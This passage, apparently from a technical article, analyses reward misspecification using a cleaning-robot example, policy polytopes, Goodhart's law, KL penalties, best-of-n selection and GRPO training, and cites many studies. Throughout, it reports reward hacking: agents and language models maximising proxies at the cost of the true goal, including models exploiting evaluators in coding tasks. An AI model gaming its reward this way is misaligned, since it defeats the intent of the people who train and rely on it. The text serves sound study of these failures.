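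J is linear in the occupancies even if the reward is not linear in the features, because R(s, a) is a fixed number for each state and action, however the designers calculated it. Suppose the reward for each step were the number of rooms cleaned multiplied by the number of entries made in that step. Cleaning, logging, and alternating between them would all earn nothing, so the robot would drive the circuit all day, even if a shift yielded only one room and two entries. No linear reward with positive weights would make such a poor circuit optimal. A nonlinear reward can therefore change which corner is best, and can favor a state with a mixture of features, but some corner is still optimal.

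The result fails when the objective is nonlinear in the occupancies. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, list exploration, diversity and imitation among the aims that can require such an objective. For example, if designers rewarded the robot for dividing its time evenly among its actions, the best point would lie in the middle of the polytope. The value of another step of logging would depend on how much logging the robot did in total, so no fixed R(s, a) could express it.

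Constraints can also produce mixtures, as the robot's limited battery did. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adds linear safety limits to the polytope and shows that the result is still a polytope, but its new corners may not correspond to deterministic policies. If a rule allows the robot to log for at most half its time, with equal weights it does best to log for half its time and clean for the rest. With only one state, no deterministic policy can do this, so the robot has to randomize.

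### Stopping on the way to the goal

The time needed to reach a goal can count against it even if reaching it takes little effort. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a process with three states: the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. The agent receives a reward of 0 per step in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large reward M at the terminal goal. People want the agent to reach the terminal goal, and the instrumental goal is an unpleasant step on the way.

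In the common state and at the instrumental goal, the agent can either move or stay indefinitely. If it moves from the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. A move from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

Take M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves spends 15 steps on average in the common state, then one at each goal. This cycle takes 17 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12 per step. In general it is

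ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

An agent that moves to the instrumental goal and stays there averages −1, which is the worst possible result.

Now suppose the agent learns a reward that gives some credit to being on the way to the goal. The value V of a state measures how much better off the agent is for being there. It is the expected sum of future rewards under optimal behavior, after subtracting the optimal average from each. Only differences in value matter, so we can set the common state's value to 0. The instrumental goal then has value 16.76 and the terminal goal 18.88. The instrumental goal is valuable because the terminal goal comes next, even though being there reduces the reward by 1.

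Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from a positive scale factor and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) r + β V

where r is the true reward and β is above 0 and at most 1. The table shows what happens as β increases.

| β | Proxy reward at instrumental goal | Proxy reward at terminal goal | Average proxy reward, always moving | Average proxy reward, staying at instrumental goal | True average of the policy with more proxy reward |
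|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

At β = 0.15, the proxy still gives the terminal goal about twelve times as much reward as the instrumental goal. But the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step and the larger one only once every 17 steps. Over 17 steps, it earns 28.3 by staying and 21.5 by completing the cycle. The comparison is again between returns per unit of a limited resource, here time.

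The best policy switches at β ≈ 0.126. When M is large and ε is small, the switch point is close to ε + 1/M, which is about 0.002 for M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, in general, if β never falls below some fixed positive level, then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximizes the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1.

The geometry explains why so little is needed. The fractions of time a policy spends in each state define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents spending all the time in one state. The points the agent can reach form a smaller triangle inside it. The corners of the smaller triangle are the policies of staying in the common state, staying at the instrumental goal, and always moving. The policy of always moving spends only 1/17 of its time at the terminal goal, so the smaller triangle is very flat.

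A reward defines a direction, and the best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. Because M is large, the true reward points almost straight towards the terminal goal. The best corner changes when the reward's direction crosses the perpendicular to the long upper edge of the triangle. The triangle is flat, so this perpendicular points in nearly the same direction as the true reward. A slight change in the reward's direction can therefore make the best policy jump to the other end of that edge, where the agent never reaches the terminal goal.

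This is possible because the agent can't visit the rewarding state often and can stay at the instrumental goal, which is valuable but unrewarding. If it couldn't stay there, always moving would remain the best policy at every β. Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for this three-state process and leave a general version to future work.

### How reward learning produces the mixture

People's choices often depend on what they expect to happen later. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste, or may dislike it but want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant that learns only that the person likes vegetables has missed that they eat them for their health.

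Marklund and colleagues model a person who compares two short segments of behavior by adding up the rewards in each segment and the value of the state in which it ends. The standard learning method assumes that the person counts only the rewards within the segments, so to fit the choices, it has to attribute the value of the final state to the reward.

The simplest case compares two single steps from the same starting state. The reward at the start is the same for both, so it cancels, and only the difference between the values of the two final states affects the choice. Theorem 2 shows that with unlimited data of this kind, and comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is the case β = 1. Theorem 3 shows that in the three-state process the agent then ends up with an average of −1 whenever

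M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

For ε = 1/15, M only has to exceed about 1.08. Marklund and colleagues expect longer segments to produce a mixture of reward and value, but they don't derive its proportions. They also warn that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition of conflation.

They find a similar pattern in experiments that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018, in which agents played Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key and complete the level. The game ends when the level is complete, so the agent can collect the reward for completing it only once. The agent can also stand on the top rung indefinitely, collecting learned reward for being there, and the trained agent did this. This is one game, and nobody measured β in it, but it has both features that make the three-state process so sensitive.

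Rewarding progress does not always have this effect. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) on bonuses that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Without discounting, such a bonus adds reward when the agent enters a promising state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. An agent on the top rung would receive the bonus once and gain nothing by standing still.

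### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

An agent in training usually improves its policy gradually, so it may pass through better policies on the way to a bad corner of the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues follow this path to explain one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

Each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest among the possible occupancies. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same way. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, a policy inside the polytope that moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. When the policy reaches a side of the polytope, it can't continue in that direction and has to slide along the side, which may reduce the true reward.

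The cleaning robot goes through both stages if the weights are 0.7 on cleaning and 0.3 on logging. A step of cleaning then earns 0.233, a step of logging 0.3 and an idle step nothing, for an average of 0.178. Suppose the robot starts by dividing each 12-step shift equally among cleaning, logging and idling. Since the shift length is fixed, total reward rises fastest if the time spent on each activity changes in proportion to how far its reward per step is above or below the average. Cleaning and logging both increase until no idle steps are left. After that, the robot can gain only by replacing cleaning with logging.

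| Stage | Cleaning steps | Logging steps | Idle steps | Learned reward | Clean rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.13 | 1.33 |
| No idle time left | 5.25 | 6.75 | 0 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| Best policy | 0 | 12 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |

The angle between the two rewards here is about 72 degrees. With equal weights it would be about 101 degrees, and the robot would clean less from the start. Real training algorithms don't follow the steepest path exactly, though Karwowski and colleagues expect most to approximate it.

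To see how often stronger optimization eventually lowers the true reward, they generated many small environments, including grids, cliffs and branching trees, and made proxies by blending pairs of random rewards. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This percentage depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in systems in use.

Their remedy is to stop early. Suppose the designers know that the angle is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that they should stop before the first step for which

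(gain in proxy reward)/(distance moved in occupancy) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's arrow)

The arrow's length is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. If the rate of gain falls along the path, as it does under steepest ascent, this stopping point gives the best worst-case result over all true rewards of a given size within that angle.

In the example, the robot gains reward at the full rate until it has no idle time left, and then at 21% of that rate. The sine of 72 degrees is 0.95, so the rule stops the robot with 1.75 clean rooms. This avoids the fall to zero but leaves far fewer clean rooms than the four the robot could have cleaned. If the designers were sure the angle was below 12 degrees, the rule would let the robot continue, because every reward that close to the proxy also favors logging.

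In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but the true reward lost by stopping averaged between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. Training data in which cleaning and logging always occur together can't provide that limit, because the angle also depends on what the robot could do if the two occurred separately. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that experts who can judge the true reward might help estimate the angle.

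Another approach is to penalize the agent for moving too far from the occupancies of a trusted policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether this could work in several gridworlds by comparing a safe policy, a policy that exploits the observed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. It looks for a penalty weight that ranks the true-reward policy first, but in many cases none exists. If the exploiting policy earns more observed reward and stays at least as close to the safe policy as the true-reward policy does, it ranks higher at every weight.

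### When two rewards can never conflict

Designers might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never conflicts with it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable. A reward is trivial on the set if every policy in the set earns the same expected total. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies identically, including ties.

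Its Theorem 1 holds in any finite Markov decision process. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set of policies are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every slight change to that policy's action probabilities. This is true of the set of all policies, and also of the set of policies whose proxy reward is within any fixed positive distance of the maximum, so ignoring poor policies does not avoid the problem.

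The proof depends on the linearity of J. Two linear functions that rank points differently must increase fastest in different directions, so some small step raises one and lowers the other. The policies before and after that step are the conflicting pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem without requiring J to be linear in the reward, which lets it prove a similar result for agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

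By this definition, even a good learned reward is hackable. With a weight of 0.9 on cleaning and 0.1 on logging, the robot earns 0.9 if it cleans one room and then stands idle, but 1.2 if it logs for the whole shift. The true reward ranks these two policies in the opposite order. Yet the policy that maximizes the learned reward cleans four rooms, as the designers want. The theorem shows that a conflicting pair exists, but not that an agent will move from the better policy to the worse one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes the definition as arguably too strict.

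Conflict is avoidable when there are finitely many policies. Theorem 2 of the paper states that, for any reward, there is then another non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it and not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' occupancies must not all lie on one line. For instance, if the robot could only clean all the time or log all the time, any non-trivial reward would rank those two policies either as the true reward does or in reverse.

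Standing idle all the time is a third deterministic policy, and its occupancies do not lie on that line. The true rewards for cleaning, logging and idling through a shift are 4, 0 and 0. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the learned rewards are 3.6, 1.2 and 0. The learned reward breaks the tie between logging and idling but does not reverse the ranking of any two policies, so the two rewards are unhackable on these three policies. If both weights are positive and sum to 1, the rewards become hackable only when the weight on cleaning falls below 0.75, where the best policy under the learned reward also changes from cleaning to logging.

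## How behavior shifts as optimization gets stronger

A robot that maximizes its learned reward exactly usually pursues only one feature. Real systems often stop short of the maximum, because training ends early or because designers penalize departures from earlier behavior. A partly optimized robot can still do some of both jobs, and a little optimization may lead it to clean more rooms than before.

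Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to fail once it becomes a target, describes what can go wrong as optimization gets stronger. The economist Charles Goodhart published the idea in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) later distinguished four forms of it, including the regressional and extremal forms.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a score equals the true value plus noise, so picking the highest scores selects for lucky errors as well as high value. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves a system into situations where the score no longer tracks the true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. A reward model that learns this will keep rewarding length beyond the point where extra length helps.

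The robot's log fits the extremal form, because its entries matched clean rooms throughout training but stop matching them in deployment. Once entries and clean rooms vary separately, though, the entries act much like noise added to the cleaning, so the mathematics of the regressional form is also useful.

### A charge for changing behavior

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the model departs from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. Let π₀(a) be the reference probability of action a, and r(a) its reward. The new policy π maximizes

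Σ π(a) r(a) − β D(π‖π₀), where D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z. With this in place of r(a), the objective becomes

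β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*. The best policy therefore multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) calls this exponential tilting and notes that nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible continuation of the text.

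Suppose the cleaning robot starts by choosing a job at random for each unit of effort. With equal weights, a unit spent on cleaning earns 0.167 and a unit spent on logging earns 0.5, so the odds of logging are exp(0.333/β) to 1. In the last column of the table, the weights are 0.7 on cleaning and 0.3 on logging, and the robot starts by dividing its effort equally among cleaning, logging and standing idle.

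| Penalty strength β | Effort spent on logging, equal weights | Clean rooms, equal weights | Clean rooms, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 50% | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 58% | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 79% | 0.83 | 1.48 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.14 | 1.31 |
| 0.03 | over 99.99% | under 0.001 | 0.39 |

The penalty restores mixed behavior, but only by making the robot randomize. The mixture depends on the reference policy and on the difference between the two returns per unit of effort, and it doesn't follow the weights. At weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the returns are equal, so the robot keeps its original even split at every β.

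With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the number of clean rooms rises and then falls, for the same reason it did on the path through the policy polytope.

The strength of optimization at a given β depends on how much reward each choice involves. If the robot made one random choice for the whole shift, between a reward of 2 and a reward of 6, it would log with probability 98% at β = 1. When it chooses separately for each unit, that probability is 58%.

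A rare exploit can delay the decline. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reference policy produces three outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores on an irrelevant feature are 0.2, 0.3 and 1. A reward with weights of 0.6 on acceptability and 0.4 on the irrelevant feature gives the outputs rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest reward.

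Average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.86 as the penalty β falls to 0.035, because the second output loses probability to the first much faster than the third gains any. The third output becomes the most likely only when β is below about 0.006, and average acceptability then falls towards 0.4. Someone who tested only moderate penalties would conclude that optimizing this reward was safe.

### Selecting from random plans

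Optimization can also work by selection. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The robot could likewise draw many random plans and carry out the highest-scoring one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) studies strong selection by considering only outcomes whose score exceeds a high threshold. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. For the robot with equal weights, V is 0.5g and X is 0.5p.

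Suppose first that both amounts have normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 1 for rooms and 3 for entries. If g and p measure differences from the average plan, the probability density of a plan is proportional to

exp(−(9g² + p²)/18)

Plans with equal density therefore lie on ellipses where 9g² + p² is constant, the same shape as the curved frontier in the earlier example with rising effort. Finding the most probable plan with a given reward is the same problem as finding the one that uses the least effort, with improbability in place of effort, so the solution is again p = 9g. A plan whose reward is 6.32 above average has, on average, 1.26 extra rooms and 11.4 extra entries.

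In general, if the features have standard deviations σ_g and σ_p, the goal's share of the extra reward is

w_g²σ_g² / (w_g²σ_g² + w_p²σ_p²)

With equal weights, this share is 10%. It rises smoothly to 50% at a cleaning weight of 0.75 and 90% at 0.9. Gao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a true reward with added normal noise. In this case, stronger selection always produces more cleaning, although using the proxy wastes part of the selection.

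The result changes if the distributions have heavy tails, meaning the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose each of the two features contributes more than x to the reward with probability 1/x². A given feature contributes more than 100 with probability 1 in 10,000, but both contribute more than 50 with probability 1 in 6.25 million. A total above 100 therefore almost always comes from one feature. If the distributions are standard normal instead, a total of 8 is about nine million times as likely to be 4 and 4 as 8 and 0.

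The difference comes from the shape of the equal-probability contours. For normal distributions, the contours bulge outward, so the most probable point with a given total has some of each feature. For heavy-tailed distributions, they bend inward, like the frontier of a robot that loses time when it changes jobs, so the most probable points have nearly all of the total in one feature. Exponential tails are the boundary case, with straight contours.

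If the two tails are equally heavy, each feature is equally likely to supply the high total. If the error's tail is heavier by a wide enough margin, the error supplies nearly all of the total. Thomas and Kwa show that the average true value of the selected outcomes then returns to its level without selection, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. For example, a building has a limited number of rooms, but a log might occasionally become enormous. A little selection would favor plans with more cleaning, but extreme selection would favor plans with enormous logs, which would include no more cleaning than average.

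This is still better than the result from the maximizing robot, which cleaned nothing. The number of entries in a random plan is independent of the number of rooms, so a plan with more entries need not have fewer rooms. If every random plan used the full budget of 12 units, three extra entries would always mean one fewer room, and the plan with the highest reward would include no cleaning.

In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects to the independence assumption. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy works in ordinary situations and fails in others. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would not in a world full of lifelike dummies. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written with superhuman skill at manipulation. Kosoy doubts that such failures resemble independent noise.

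Thomas and Kwa accept that independence fails in practice, and they expect ambitious plans to vary more in value and be harder to evaluate. Kosoy's objection applies to split weights because the goal and proxy coincided in training and may compete for the same effort afterwards. The model therefore explains how selection divides between two features, but the shape of their tails alone cannot guarantee a good outcome.

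### Large rewards for small changes

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not solve the problem of heavy tails. If the reward under the reference policy has a heavy tail and a finite mean, some other distribution has an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy (Theorem 1).

The proof increases the probability of a very rare, high-reward event. Suppose again that the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², which gives an average of 2. A reward above 10,000 then has a probability of 1 in 100 million. Raising that probability to 1 in 1,000 increases the average reward to about 22, but the divergence is only about 0.01. The new policy behaves like the old one 99.9% of the time, so the average true value hardly changes if its distribution has a light tail.

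This can't happen when the reward is normally distributed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that a divergence of K can then raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the reward's standard deviation. With the same divergence, the average could rise by at most 0.15 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. Light tails are not enough without independence. In one of their examples, the true value is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from true values in that range, so the average true value cannot grow beyond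 it. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of this average at 0, but it should be 1, because true values near 1 need slightly less error to reach a given high score.

To see which case applies in practice, they had two reward models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. One also scored 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, and the one ambiguous result was consistent with a light tail. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, but the divergence from the chat model would be 13.35 because the chat model was very unlikely to produce that sequence. These results are reassuring about those two models, although a stronger search might find higher rewards.

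### What happened in experiments

Gao and colleagues made the best-known early measurements of overoptimization in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons from the fixed model. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the fixed model's score, which they called the gold reward.

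They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is no longer the penalty strength. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples and successfully used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the reward fell more slowly.

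Adding a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. These findings may depend on the training settings.

Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall in gold reward, because the gold reward would then keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, so they suggest that answers with large errors also tend to be of low quality. In both explanations, the errors are not independent noise.

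Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2026, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the gain at the peak grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and that the divergence developers allow should grow with log M. For the smallest proxy, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, though log M alone did almost as well, at 99.0%. Under either formula, additional data brings diminishing gains. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by only about 40%.

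### Curves with other shapes

Khalaf and colleagues tried to establish when the true reward must have a single peak. They rank answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. The density of u for the best of n answers is

n uⁿ⁻¹

so a larger n always moves probability towards higher scores. Their Theorem 1 states that for best-of-n sampling and similar methods, the average of any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as optimization increases. This allows four shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

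The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average value is 0.40 for one sample, 0.61 for three, 0.05 for 50 and 0.63 for 1,000, so it rises, falls and then rises again. The proof relies on a result about a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with n.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a single peak under the narrower condition that the average true value rises with the proxy score up to some level and falls above it. Once an extra sample stops helping, no later one helps either. The condition may hold for each prompt and still fail for the average over prompts. If easy prompts peak early and hard ones peak late, the combined curve can have several turning points, so a developer who sees a decline can't be sure it will continue.

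Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find the same four shapes for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. The system succeeds if the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest among the incorrect ones. If the scores are normally distributed, their averages determine whether a second sample helps, but their spreads determine what happens as n grows. Accuracy rises and then falls towards zero when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. Yano and colleagues estimate that the incorrect answers catch up at about

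n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose the averages differ by 1 and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the estimate is 7 samples. At 1.3 it is about 260, and at 1.2 about 270,000. In the last case, a test with 1,000 samples would probably give no hint of the eventual fall.

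This decline happens even though normal distributions have light tails, because the spread of the scores depends on whether the answer is correct. The pattern seems common. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had larger variance.

Wahi (2026) shows in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the effect of optimization also depends on which outputs the proxy overrates, using exact calculations for five possible outputs. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. Under best-of-n sampling, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 as n increases, then falls towards 0.10. Another proxy gives its highest score to the most common output, which is worthless, so the true reward falls from the start.

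### When capability changes the costs

So far the robot's abilities have stayed the same while it optimized harder. A more capable robot may also need less effort to produce each unit of a feature, and this can change which feature it pursues.

Suppose the robot has equal weights and still needs 3 units of effort to clean a room, but at first needs 10 units to add a log entry without cleaning. It cleans four rooms. As it improves, the effort per entry falls to 5 units and then to 3.1, and it still cleans four rooms. At 2.9 units, it adds about 4.1 entries and cleans nothing. Its learned reward rises only from 2 to 2.07, so someone monitoring that reward would see almost no sign of the change.

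A KL penalty makes the switch more gradual. With β = 0.01 and a reference policy that divides effort evenly, the share of effort that goes to logging rises from 8% to 97% as the effort each entry takes falls from 3.5 to 2.5.

Greater capability doesn't always favor the proxy. If cleaning and logging each take half as much effort as before, the robot's choice stays the same. If cleaning becomes easier faster than logging does, a robot that used to log may start to clean.

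Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. In five cases larger agents achieved less true reward, and in four of those the drop came with a sudden change in behavior, which the researchers call a phase transition.

One traffic reward used the cars' average speed in place of average commuting time. Agents with small networks merged their car onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car's passengers never arrived. In the epidemic simulation, the reward left out political costs, and a larger agent imposed restrictions much earlier, before the public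 could see much sign of infection.

Four of the nine rewards contained the right features with the wrong weights, so they are the closest to split weights. Only one of the four led to a lower true reward as the agents got larger, and the drop was sudden. Another lowered the true reward when agents trained for longer. This roughly fits a switch point, where most errors in the weights do no harm and a few do a great deal. But four cases are little evidence, and Pan and colleagues did not measure how much effort each behavior took. The larger agents may have found strategies that the smaller ones could not carry out.

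*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tests the role of relative returns more directly. During reinforcement learning, small language models solved tasks properly for a period and then returned to exploiting the reward. Allowing at most 10 correct solutions to contribute to each training update, instead of 50, shortened that period and brought the exploits back sooner. When the tasks were easier, one of the two models never returned to exploiting the reward, while the other, which solved fewer tasks, still did.

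Other recent results are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in a coding environment, visible exploits appeared only in models large enough to show, under direct questioning, that they could model the evaluator. But *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and the stronger ones were better at building programs that also worked in other situations.

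*EvilGenie* (2025) also found less reward hacking among more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but no significant trend over time across all tested models. It could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks. The effort needed per unit of reward would explain such a shift, because a more capable model can solve easy tasks properly with little effort, while on hard tasks an exploit may still take less effort than a proper solution.

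## Language models trained on a sum of two rewards

Developers often train a language model on a sum of several rewards with fixed weights, such as one reward for correct answers and one for short answers. Such experiments test the part of the argument about maximizing, which is whether a weighted sum leads a model to pursue whichever feature brings the most reward for the effort. They do not test how a learned reward comes to have split weights, because the developers set the weights by hand and the model could earn each reward separately from the start.

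Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, ran the most direct test. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an advantage

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/s

where r_i is the answer's total reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by s.

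### Guessing and solving

Li and colleagues first analysed a simple model with one reward for correctness and another that is easier to earn, such as brevity. Let w_g be the weight on correctness and w_p the weight on brevity. For each prompt, the language model can guess, try to solve the problem, or do something that earns nothing. A guess is always short and is correct with probability η. An attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the correctness reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing if it fails.

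The average reward for solving, minus the average reward for guessing, is

(1 − η)(ρ w_g − w_p)

so solving earns more when

w_g/w_p > 1/ρ

This is the same switch point as the cleaning robot's, with attempts in place of effort. Apart from answers that earn both rewards, a correct answer takes 1/ρ attempts on average and a short one takes one. If attempts succeed 40% of the time, the model tries for correct answers only when correctness has more than 2.5 times the weight of brevity. The probability η does not affect the switch point because both actions earn the double reward equally often.

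An algorithm that follows the exact gradient of the average reward eventually always chooses the better action. With equal weights, that action is guessing, unless attempts to solve always succeed. Theorem 1 of the paper extends this result to GRPO. The theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives more for earning one of them than for earning neither. If η and ρ are both below 1, the probability of guessing tends to 1, regardless of how the model behaved at first.

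In one of their calculations, ρ is 0.9, η is 0.1, and the model starts out nine times as likely to solve as to guess. Solving becomes more common at first, because it scores higher than doing nothing, but guessing then replaces it. If correctness really matters nine times as much as brevity, solving is worth 0.83 and guessing 0.19, so the true reward rises and then falls. Guessing takes about 10,000 updates to reach 99%. The theorem describes average updates over unlimited time, and when ρ or η is close to 1, the change can be so slow that a real training run would end before it is complete.

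If attempts never fail, guessing and solving tie. In theory, a model that starts with equal probabilities of each keeps them equal. But when Li and colleagues simulated training with randomly sampled groups, random variation led the model to favor one action, which was guessing in about half of 1,000 runs.

### How GRPO can erase a small weight

With unequal weights, GRPO does not follow the switch point exactly, because it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and two of them are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the two short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each short answer has an advantage of 1.73. If the weight were 0.001, the rewards and the standard deviation would both be a hundred times smaller,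 and the advantage would still be 1.73.

The small weight matters only when the group also contains a correct answer. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight answers contain no correct one.

The table gives the largest ratio of brevity weight to correctness weight at which training still ends with a model that solves the problems. Li and colleagues calculated the GRPO values for groups of eight answers, assuming no answer can earn both rewards.

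| Success rate ρ | Exact gradient | GRPO, mostly solving at first | GRPO, mostly guessing at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Compared with the exact gradient, GRPO tolerates a larger weight on brevity on easy problems and a smaller one on hard problems. The zero for hard problems means that guessing won at every fraction down to 0.001. Because a training set usually contains both kinds of problem, Li and colleagues conclude that no single weight is safe.

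GRPO can also settle on a mixture. With ρ at 0.7 and η at 0.1, this happens when the weight on brevity is between 0.78 and 1 times the weight on correctness. At a ratio of 0.9, the model ends up guessing 74% of the time and solving 26% of the time, although always guessing would earn more. The mixture is stable because each action does better when it is rare. When nearly every answer is a wrong guess, a correct solution earns only slightly more than the others, but dividing by a tiny standard deviation gives it a large advantage. When nearly every answer is an attempt to solve, the failures pull down the group's average, and a guess tends to beat it. This randomizing comes from the training algorithm, since the reward itself is still highest at a corner.

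### What happened to the trained models

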